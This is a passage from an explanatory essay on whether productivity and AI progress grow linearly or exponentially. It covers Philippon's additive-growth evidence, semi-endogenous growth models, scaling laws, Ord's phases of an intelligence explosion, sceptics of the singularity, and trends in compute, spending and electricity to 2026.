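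Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, tested that assumption against a linear alternative. Both models fit US data from 1947 to 1983 about equally well, but when Philippon used those years to forecast TFP from 1984 to 2019, the linear model was much more accurate. If we set TFP to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since, reaching 2.76 in 2019. An exponential curve that agrees with this line in both 1947 and 1983 would have reached 3.54. The linear model also explains the slowdown in US productivity growth that has long puzzled economists, because the same yearly gain was 2.45% of TFP in 1947 but only about 0.9% by 2019.

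Philippon then made ten-year and twenty-year forecasts throughout 1900 to 2019, each using only earlier data. The exponential model's errors for the United States were 25% to 40% larger than the linear model's. The linear model also did better in every country in a set of 23. It fitted even Taiwan, where TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017 and the exponential model predicted a much larger rise.

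However, these 23 countries are not separate tests of how invention works. A country that is catching up can copy technology from abroad, and its growth slows as it runs out of things to copy. The United States is the most informative case because it was arguably at the technological frontier throughout, which is why Philippon started there.

#### Does linear productivity mean linear technology?

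The linear result partly depends on how economists define TFP. Philippon's measure treats technology as multiplying the combined output of workers and machines. If technology instead multiplies only the contribution of workers, the corresponding index is TFP to the power 1.43. The straight line from 1 to 2.76 then curves upward, rising from 1 to about 4.3. Philippon's measure also includes the effects of better education. Without them, US productivity growth slows somewhat even relative to a linear trend.

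Even when TFP grows linearly, living standards grow faster than linearly, because better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more machines. Output per hour rises by larger and larger amounts, although its percentage growth rate gradually falls towards zero.

Philippon supports the linear view by imagining that the productivity boom of the 1930s, which followed the spread of electricity, had come twenty years earlier. Under exponential growth, every later improvement would have built on the higher level, and US GDP would now be about twice as large. Under linear growth it would be about 15% larger, which Philippon finds far more plausible. He also objects to the common example of the microscope, which helps researchers find new drugs, because this would produce exponential growth only if the drugs helped people build better microscopes.

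#### Breaks in the line

A single straight line does not fit the whole record. Philippon finds that the yearly gain in US TFP more than tripled around 1930, when factories and households were adopting electricity and the internal combustion engine on a large scale. For earlier centuries, he used British GDP per person to build a rough substitute for TFP. This measure was flat until some time between 1650 and 1700, then rose slowly, and from about 1830 rose four times as fast. The initial rise may have little to do with technology, because the data do not show whether people had simply begun to work longer hours.

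In *Is growth linear, not exponential?* (The Roots of Progress), Jason Crawford found the evidence for linear growth in the twentieth century compelling. But he argued that a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, is not linear growth over the long run. A theory of long-run growth would have to explain when the slope increases and by how much.

Philippon suggests that a break has a 0.5% to 1% chance of happening each year, or about one every 100 to 200 years. In his model, each break sets the new yearly gain as a percentage of TFP's level at the time. If that percentage were always the same, the straight lines would add up to exponential growth over many centuries. In fact it rose from 0.35% at the first break to 0.82% at the second and 3.26% at the third. Crawford objects that long-run acceleration seems to require breaks to become more frequent, which a constant yearly chance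 would not produce. He also asks why computers have not yet caused a break. One may still come, since electric power also took decades after its invention to affect productivity.

#### A later test

*Report likelihood ratios*, a LessWrong essay, criticised Philippon for not calculating how probable the data were under each model. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) have since made a similar comparison in *Is Growth Additive?*. Using US data from 1890 to 2022, excluding 1942 to 1946, they calculated the probability each model gave to the level TFP reached ten years later. They let the additive model's yearly gain and the exponential model's percentage growth rate drift over time.

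The data up to 1960 could not distinguish the linear model from the exponential one. By 2022 the probability of the linear model was close to 1, even when the calculation began with a strong presumption in favour of the exponential model. Professional economists' productivity forecasts also matched the linear model better. The abstract of the NBER version reports strong evidence for linear growth in the United States, but describes the international data only as consistent with it.

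Callum Jones and his co-authors acknowledge that they can reject the strong upward curve of the exponential model but not every weaker curve. Post-war US productivity therefore fits a feedback exponent near 0, but it could also fit a somewhat higher value below 1. The number of researchers grew over the same decades, so the exponent for a constant research effort would be even lower.

### S-curves in single technologies

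*The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987) describes the S-curve of a single technology as a cycle that runs from a breakthrough to the next barrier. Research is most productive just after the breakthrough, when many obvious improvements remain, and becomes less productive as they run out.

Progress in another field may then remove the barrier. In the seventeenth century, Newton and other scientists knew that sailors needed a clock that kept accurate time on a moving ship. The eventual solution was a spring-driven chronometer, but good spring steel was hard to make before Huntsman developed the crucible process in the 1740s. Cases like this support the idea that one invention can make others easier, but they also show why a technology can be stuck for decades, since clockmakers could not predict when somebody would produce better steel.

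Crawford argues in *Exponential growth is the baseline* (The Roots of Progress), as Kurzweil does, that the S-curves of individual technologies can add up to exponential growth across a whole economy. This can happen even if each technology adds no more than the last, as long as more and more of them arrive. Suppose each technology adds one unit to output over its lifetime. If ten technologies mature each decade, total output rises from 10 to 20, 30 and 40, which is linear. If the number maturing doubles each decade, output rises from 10 to 30, 70 and 150, which is close to exponential. If fewer mature each decade, growth slows and may stop.

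Moore's law is the best-known case of long exponential growth in one technology. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years for decades, but chipmakers have needed far more researchers to keep up that pace. Accounting for the added researchers, Philippon thinks progress in chips was probably faster than linear but slower than exponential.

Other trends that once looked exponential have levelled off. According to Crawford, energy use per person grew exponentially for about two centuries, then stopped rising around 1970. In aviation, Roodman notes that the first Moon landing and the first commercial flights of the Boeing 747 were half a century old in 2020. Aviation had changed much more in the half-century before them than in the half-century after. Both cases show that a long record of exponential growth does not guarantee that a successor will appear when a technology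 reaches its limits. Neither means that technology as a whole stopped improving, since computing advanced rapidly in the same decades and people can get more out of the same amount of energy.

People can also disagree about the shape of a curve. In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, one commenter cited studies in which the prices of some chemicals had improved exponentially for more than 30 years. Another thought many graphs from the same research were levelling off, and added that many small S-curves can combine into one large one, in which case growth would eventually slow in the whole economy too.

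### What can the record tell us about the future?

Estimates of r for different periods are hard to compare. Over thousands of years, r is estimated at about 1.5 to 2, but in those calculations better technology also increased the number of inventors. In the United States since 1947, r has been close to 0, while richer people were having fewer children. The long acceleration is therefore evidence about what happens when technology produces more researchers, and much weaker evidence that better tools alone can keep growth exponential. Roodman considers AI the most plausible way for such an acceleration to happen again.

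None of these studies provides a rule for predicting future growth. Roodman's equation points to explosive growth around the middle of this century, and Hanson's points to a new growth mode with a doubling time of weeks. Philippon's implies that the percentage growth rate will fall until the next break. Von Foerster's curve fitted two thousand years of data, but population growth began to depart from it within a decade of its publication. Accelerations can also be hard to notice. Philippon calculates that a forecaster with the linear model and good British data would not have recognised the acceleration of 1830 until about 1850.

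## When does self-reinforcing growth slow down anyway?

Growth can slow even when every invention helps the next. This happens if each percentage gain takes more research than the last, if the feedback loop cannot get shorter, or if some steps in research stay slow while the others speed up.

### Ideas that become harder to find

In 1995 Charles Jones proposed the semi-endogenous growth model, on which several recent models of AI progress build. In Ord's notation, its central equation is:

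rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the technology level, as before.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher, which sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. When it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. When it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many, because people who work at the same time often make the same discovery or struggle to coordinate.
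- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. When it is 0, a fixed number of researchers can raise A by the same percentage every year. When it is above 0, that percentage falls as A rises.

With a fixed number of researchers, δ × L^λ is a constant, so this is the growth equation with r = 1 − β. To solve it, multiply both sides by β × A^(β−1). The left side is then the speed at which A^β rises, and the right side is β × δ × L^λ, which never changes. So A^β rises in a straight line:

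A^β = starting value + β × δ × L^λ × t

A eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/β). When β is 0.5, A grows as the square of time. When β is 1, it grows linearly, because the help from better tools and the added difficulty cancel out. When β is 3, it grows as the cube root of time, and each doubling takes eight times as long as the one before.

American corn yields grew almost linearly between 1980 and 2008. According to an essay in an OECD book, agricultural research in the United States stayed roughly constant over that period, while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from roughly 100 to 150. The yearly growth rate therefore fell from 1.5% to 1%.

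#### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

Chipmakers kept their progress exponential by expanding their research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper defines research productivity as the percentage improvement in a technology divided by the number of researchers, and estimates β from how fast this ratio falls as the technology improves. The figures below come from the 2017 working-paper version and assume that λ is 1. The crops have two estimates because the paper measures research effort in two ways.

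| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| US listed companies, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 6.3 or 3.8 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 |
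| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 |

Chips have one of the lowest values of β, even though their research productivity fell faster than the whole economy's. Research productivity for chips fell by 7% a year while transistor density grew by about 35%, and 7 divided by 35 gives a β of 0.2. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while productivity grew by only about 1.5%, so β is much higher.

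Even a β of 0.2 slows growth substantially over time. If chipmakers had kept their research effort at its 1971 level, the equation implies that density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of about three millionfold. The yearly growth rate would have dropped from about 35% to 9% over that period.

Bloom and colleagues also examined the whole American economy to check whether new fields make up for slowdowns in old ones. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth has been flat or falling, so new fields have not fully made up for those slowdowns.

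Another dispute is over what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues count percentage improvements, and they grant that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. A steady gain of 1.5 bushels a year from constant research means that ideas are getting harder to find by their definition, but not by one that counts absolute improvements. Both sides can agree that yields followed a straight line. Their factual disagreement is more about research effort, because a β far above 1 for corn requires research on corn to have grown rapidly.

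Patents per unit of research input, by contrast, are rising, according to a study of 45 years of patenting by American firms presented in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026). But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Many firms never patent anything, and Charles Jones points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that a patent from 1980 may not be comparable with one from 2020 because law and policy have changed. More patents per researcher would also not keep growth exponential if each patent raised productivity by a smaller percentage.

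#### What if the number of researchers stops growing?

If the number of researchers grows by n% a year, A eventually grows by λn/β% a year. So in this model, exponential progress depends on exponential growth in the number of researchers.

Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2% yearly growth in American income per person since the 1950s. Most of the rest came from longer schooling, a rising share of people in research, and a better match between people and jobs as discrimination declined. None of these can continue forever, and if they all stopped, growth would eventually fall to about 0.3% a year. How long such a slowdown takes depends on β. If technology grows by 2% a year and its long-run rate is 1%, growth takes about 14 years to slow to 1.5% when β is 3, but about 200 years when β is 0.2.

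A shrinking population has a more drastic effect. Suppose the number of researchers falls by 1% a year forever and λ is 1. All future research adds up to only 100 years of work at today's rate. If technology is now improving by 1% a year and β is 3, it can never exceed 1.59 times its present level. Even if β is 0, so that ideas never get harder to find, the limit is about 2.7 times the present level. Technology levels off because too few people are left to improve it, even though better technology is still possible.

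Jones (2022) writes in *The End of Economic Growth?* that "living standards stagnate for a population that vanishes". Women in high-income countries already have fewer than two children on average. But fewer than ten million of the world's more than seven billion people work full-time in research, so Jones thinks there is ample room to add researchers over the next century even if the population shrinks. Tripling the number of researchers would eventually raise incomes by about 44%, and a sevenfold increase would raise them by about 91%.

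#### AI systems in place of human researchers

AI could remove the dependence on population. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let A stand for the efficiency of their software. If C is the computing power available for research, the amount of AI labour is C × A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. Putting this in place of L gives:

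rate of improvement = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays constant, the feedback exponent r is 1 + λ − β, rather than the 1 − β that applies with a fixed number of human researchers. The extra λ arises because better technology also produces more researchers, as better farming did in Kremer's model of population.

Growth is super-exponential when β is less than λ, exponential when they are equal, and slower than exponential when β is greater. If λ is 1, the β of 0.2 for chips gives an r of 1.8, so growth is super-exponential. A β of 2 makes growth linear, even though AI does all the research. The economy-wide β of 3.4 gives an r of −1.4, so progress would be slower than linear.

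The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the number of times the technology level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the American economy. Forecasters try to estimate this return for AI software because the feedback exponent for AI research is above 1 exactly when the return is above 1.

Because A measures efficiency here, the model describes a growing number of artificial researchers who don't become more intelligent. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

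### A minimum length for each round

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. Developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. It can be seconds when an AI system rewrites the software that organises its own work, or months when researchers design a better way to train a model. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology for printing the most advanced chips, could take decades.

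The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. The slower ones also seem likely to have a minimum length. If that minimum is T years, t/T rounds fit into t years. The shape of the curve then depends on what each round adds:

- If every round adds a fixed amount g, the level after t years is A₀ + (g/T) × t, where A₀ is the starting level. This is a straight line.
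- If every round adds a fixed percentage p, the level is A₀ × (1 + p)^(t/T), which is exponential growth.

If each round takes three months, a gain of 10 points per round adds 40 points a year, while a gain of 20% per round roughly doubles the level each year.

Progress can speed up a lot before rounds reach this minimum length. Suppose that the first round takes 12 months, each later round takes half as long as the one before, and every round adds 10 points to some measure of capability. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months, so capability would become infinite after two years. If no round can take less than three months, progress is the same for the first 21 months, but after that capability rises linearly by 40 points a year.

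If each round of invention takes some minimum time, only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date, so growth cannot become infinite by then. Even when all rounds take equally long, growth can remain super-exponential if each round adds a larger percentage than the last. It becomes linear only if each round adds the same absolute amount.

#### Ord's phases of an intelligence explosion

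Ord finds it quite plausible that each round would improve AI by a fixed percentage. An intelligence explosion could then go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the rounds get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. AI does all the research and the rounds can get no shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase.
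4. AI approaches some upper limit, and its progress levels off in an S-curve.

In this scenario, AI progress slows twice relative to its earlier path, first when the growth rate stops rising and later when the level approaches its limit. If each round instead added a fixed amount, the first and third phases would be straight lines, and the third would be much steeper.

Progress could still be too fast to manage if growth became steady again. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace.

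#### Why measurements cannot settle the question

Someone with only the first 21 months of data in the example could not tell whether capability was about to become infinite or settle into linear growth. Ord concludes more generally that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the growth equation. A feedback exponent above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and an exponent below 1 is some evidence against it, but the exponent could change as AI improves.

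The measurements are also noisy, which matters most when the exponent is close to 1. Ord suggests looking at how the exponent is changing, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. Ord adds that it may be good policy to require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main phases of training.

### Steps that stay slow

A research project can also contain steps that AI cannot speed up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up the 90 days of analysis and programming but not the ten-day experiment. If AI does the 90 days of work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. At 100 times faster it takes 10.9 days, and at 1,000 times faster, 10.09 days. The project always takes at least the ten days of the experiment, so AI can make it at most ten times faster.

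Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law. If A is the speed of AI relative to people, the speed of the whole project relative to its original speed is:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/A)

The first tenfold improvement in AI makes projects more than five times faster, but the third makes them only 8% faster. If each project adds a fixed amount to technology, progress settles into linear growth at ten times the pre-AI rate. If each project adds a fixed percentage, progress settles into exponential growth, with a growth rate ten times the original.

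This calculation assumes that the list of steps stays the same. Researchers with plenty of fast AI labour could change it, for instance by running several experiments at once or using simulations to choose the most informative ones. If the slow part shrinks from a tenth of the original time to a hundredth, the maximum speedup rises from tenfold to 100-fold. The law therefore implies a permanent limit only if some slow steps can't be shortened, replaced or skipped.

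Some historical evidence suggests that slow steps matter. In one version of Jones's model, growth explodes once machines do a large enough share of research tasks. If β is two-thirds, for instance, the threshold is two-thirds of the tasks. Computers, lasers and the internet have taken over research tasks for a century or more, yet growth in the United States has not accelerated. Jones acknowledges that growth might have slowed without these technologies. Jones also discusses the possibility that research tasks depend on one another, so that essential tasks that are hard to improve limit overall progress.

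### Sceptics of an intelligence explosion

#### Thorstad's case

Thorstad combines several of these arguments in a case against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In a 2014 model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad argues that the evidence is too weak to support such a strong claim, not that the outcome is physically impossible.

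Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this problem, because it comes from the supply of discoveries, not from the researchers.

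The case for a plateau also rests on bottlenecks such as building factories, physical limits on computing, and the weak link between computing power and performance. As computing power has grown exponentially, chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction have improved only linearly. But whether such gains count as linear depends partly on the scale used to measure them, as with Elo ratings.

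The fishing argument depends on the size of β. Thorstad warns that even slightly diminishing returns would add up over many rounds of self-improvement. This is true in Jones's equation if the number of researchers is fixed. But if AI does the research and β is less than λ, AI labour grows fast enough to outweigh the added difficulty, and progress keeps accelerating. Moore's law, one of Thorstad's main examples of diminishing returns, has a β of only 0.2. The argument therefore holds only if β is higher in AI research than in chips, or rises as AI improves.

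β can change within a field, so it might rise. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in cancer treatment rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell. Early progress in AI could likewise give too optimistic a picture of later progress.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to Chalmers's example of Alan Turing. The example comes from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had found the easy improvements. It also treats intelligence and the ability to design intelligent machines as the same thing. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

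Bostrom's case rests on a different formula:

speed of improvement in intelligence = design effort / difficulty of further improvement

Bostrom suggests the difficulty might stay low for a long time. If the first human-level AI were a simulation of a human brain, for example, programmers could quickly simplify it and make it run faster. Thorstad accepts that improvement might be rapid at first but sees no reason to think it would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence. Bostrom also expects such improvements to bring diminishing returns before long.

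#### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil with the idea of a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the structure of the human brain gets harder to understand as researchers learn more about it. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* explains their argument that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware. Developers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying brains, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that researchers were unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045 unless science sped up enormously.

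Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Language models have since supported the general point in a different way, because developers trained them on large amounts of text without first working out how the brain produces language.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert applied the complexity brake to AI development itself in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from 2026. Lambert accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and expected rapid progress in 2026. But he thinks that growing friction will make the long-run trend look more linear than exponential, for three main reasons:

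- AI systems are good at improving a single measure, such as how well a model predicts text, but the best researchers have to balance many goals at once. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance.
- Adding more AI agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher can direct three or four at a time, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for them every day. Agents based on similar models also tend to come up with similar solutions.
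- People decide which projects get computing power, and companies are unlikely to hand over billions of dollars' worth of it to an AI system working alone.

The diminishing returns from adding agents correspond to a low λ. If λ is 0.5, for example, 10,000 agents make progress only 100 times as fast as one. A low λ weakens the feedback from AI labour, but growth can still be super-exponential if β is even lower. The limit on human attention would disappear if AI systems could choose the tasks and judge the results themselves, but Lambert doubts that they will soon replace the intuition of the best researchers.

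A reader commented on the essay that new models would produce much better training data for their successors, which would cancel out the added complexity. The reader predicted that the best mathematician in 2027 would be an AI, with programming and then physics to follow. This argument is strongest in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the results. It is weaker against Lambert's first point, which is about research with several goals and no single test of success.

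Friction makes progress linear only if it increases. If it always removes a third of the gain, a 15% improvement per round becomes 10%, and growth is still exponential. For growth to become linear with rounds of equal length, the gain has to fall from 10% per round to 5% by the time the level has doubled, and to 2.5% by the time it has doubled again. In the essay, Lambert expects models to become more complex to build and each additional agent to contribute less, but does not estimate how quickly these losses will grow.

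## What happens to AI progress if compute, data and money grow more slowly?

AI developers have always relied on both self-reinforcing invention and yearly increases in computing power (compute). According to Epoch AI, training compute has grown exponentially since 2010, mostly because of higher spending and partly because of better hardware.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, compute per dollar about 1.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. If investment stopped growing and the other two factors kept growing at the same rates, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. But algorithmic efficiency might then grow more slowly too, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

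### Scaling laws

Language models learn by predicting text, and their loss measures how far off the predictions are. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss falls as a power of training compute. A common form of this scaling law is:

loss = floor + constant × compute^(−s)

The floor is the loss that remains however much compute developers use, since no model can predict text perfectly. If s is 0.1, using ten times as much compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about 1,000 times as much compute. Steady percentage cuts in the loss above the floor therefore require exponential growth in compute.

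Two years after Kaplan's team published its advice, Jordan Hoffmann's team found that developers should increase training data faster than Kaplan's team had recommended, in equal proportion to model size. This rule is known as Chinchilla scaling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments.

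Genewein and colleagues add that scaling laws have predicted results well over limited ranges, but that simple ones sometimes break down. The laws also leave out the compute that models use after training. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) points out that models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to use more of this compute while working on a problem. And a scaling law that predicts a model's loss does not directly predict which tasks the model can do.

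### Linear growth in compute

Suppose capability, on some scale, is proportional to compute raised to the power a. The table compares compute that quadruples every year with compute that rises by 3 units every year. Both start at 1 unit and reach 4 after a year.

| Year | Exponential compute | Capability, a = 1 | Capability, a = 0.5 | Linear compute | Capability, a = 1 | Capability, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
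| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,024 | 31 | 31 | 5.6 |

If compute grows exponentially, so does capability for any a above 0, though more slowly when a is lower. If compute grows linearly, capability eventually grows in proportion to time raised to the power a, which is a straight line when a is 1. When a is 0.5, capability still grows without limit but more slowly than linearly, and the yearly gain falls from 1 in the first year to 0.28 in the tenth.

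The slowdown looks different on a scale like the ECI, where multiplying compute by a given factor might add a fixed number of points. If each quadrupling added 10 points, compute that quadrupled every year would add 100 points in ten years, while compute that kept growing by the first year's increase would add only about 25.

Slowing compute to linear growth would take more than a halt in spending growth. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, developers could buy about 50% more compute each year than the year before, even if their spending stopped growing. Compute would grow linearly only if performance per dollar also stopped improving, or if something else limited how much compute developers could add each year. Even then, growth would stop once new chips only replaced worn-out ones. If each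 chip lasted six years and companies bought the same amount of compute every year, that would happen after six years.

### The inputs in late 2026

#### Chips

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This growth is still exponential, with a doubling time of nine months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

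The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, is growing faster than compute capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put agent capacity's growth at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute.

The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the rest of the industry's. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, partly because they are taking a larger share of the world's chips, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains. The two companies probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the total. Growth in compute for the leading models could therefore slow even if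 growth in chip production does not.

#### Money

A few very large companies, often called hyperscalers, own most AI data centres. A chart from the asset manager Vanguard, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, shows their capital spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026. Analysts expect it to reach $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay almost flat until 2030. But such forecasts have been far too low before. According to The Next Web (2026), Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

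Spending cannot keep growing at its present rate for long. Epoch AI estimates that total capital spending on AI in 2026 is nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and that hyperscalers' spending is growing by about 70% a year. If AI spending grew by 70% a year and world output by 5%, both before adjusting for inflation, AI spending would reach 10% of world output in just under five years, in 2031, and 100% about five years after that. If AI spending grew by 30% a year instead, it would reach 10% in about 11 years.

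If spending then grew only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year after inflation, and chips kept improving at the recent rate, the amount of new compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year. It would double every 19 months instead of every nine. This would be a large slowdown, but compute would still grow exponentially. How long chips can keep improving depends partly on physical limits.

The companies' own income may limit spending sooner. Epoch AI finds that the combined operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is growing by about 23% a year. If these trends continue, their capital spending will exceed that cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The companies can keep spending by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling shares. The Decoder reports that Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares. All five companies remain profitable because accountants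 spread the cost of a data centre over its lifetime.

#### Electricity

In its *World Energy Outlook* for 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, twice the current level (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That is growth of only 15–20% a year. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres is growing faster and rose by 50% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

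Newer chips also do more computing with the same power. OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its compute roughly quadrupled, so compute per watt rose by about a third each year. If the industry's chips improved at that rate and its power use grew by 50% a year, its compute would double every year. This rough calculation suggests that power would have to grow faster than 50% a year to support the present 2.5-fold growth in new compute.

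Connecting data centres to the grid may be the slowest step. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting for a connection worldwide, including renewable power, storage and large users such as data centres. Better grid technology and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of them in the near term. Such limits could make growth more linear. If grid operators could connect only a fixed number of gigawatts a year, the power supply for AI would grow linearly, although compute would grow faster as chips became more efficient.

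#### Training data

Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data. Chinchilla scaling increases both in equal proportion, so a developer who quadruples compute needs twice as much data. Quadrupling compute every year for ten years would require about 1,000 times as much data, and people do not write new text anywhere near that quickly.

Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by having models generate their own. A model can, for example, attempt tasks in a simulation and learn from the results. But producing data this way uses compute, so progress then depends more on the supply of chips and power.

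### A forecast with slower compute growth

How much would a slowdown in compute delay AI? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, addressed this using METR's time horizon. Their model starts with two equations:

time horizon = a function of (A × C)

rate of improvement in A = constant × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, C is the compute used for training and E is the compute used for experiments. The second equation is Jones's, with experimental compute in place of researchers. So when E grows exponentially, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

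The time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this is possible only if the time horizon is proportional to some power of A × C. If a is that power, and training and experimental compute grow together, the result is:

growth rate of time horizon = a × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Slower compute growth thus slows both the growth of training runs and research on algorithms. If the growth rate of compute halves, for instance from fourfold to twofold a year, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves. A horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every 14 months.

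Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. They assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that. In this scenario, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches a one-month horizon seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer at 80% because AI reaches that milestone later, so more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown.

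Under the paper's equations, linear growth in compute would make the time horizon grow slightly faster than linearly, because algorithms would continue to improve. The paper estimates a at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β. If λ and β are both 1, linear growth in experimental compute makes A rise with the square of time. A × C then rises with the cube of time, and the time horizon rises with time to the power of about 1.4.

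#### How reliable is the forecast?

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether *a* stays constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. After the researchers allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, compute raised to a single fixed power explained about 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon. They inferred most of these horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them directly.

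The curve flattened for the largest models. One likely reason is that Meta trained Llama models of different sizes on the same text, so the larger ones had relatively little data for their size. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, the figure rose to about 95%, but weak evidence of diminishing returns remained. Allowing *a* to fall as compute grows lengthened the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

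The model also assumes that compute, not labour, limits research on algorithms. Adding human researchers makes little difference. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could make a larger difference if their work can replace experiments, a possibility the main model excludes.

Recent AI progress does not fit strict proportionality to compute growth very well. METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled more than twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019. Yet OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, roughly in line with the long-run growth of training compute. Something other than compute growth, such as better training methods, probably contributed to the faster pace. Such factors could also contribute to progress if compute grew more slowly. *Measuring AI Ability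 to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted only a partial slowdown in that case, because developers would invest more in algorithms.

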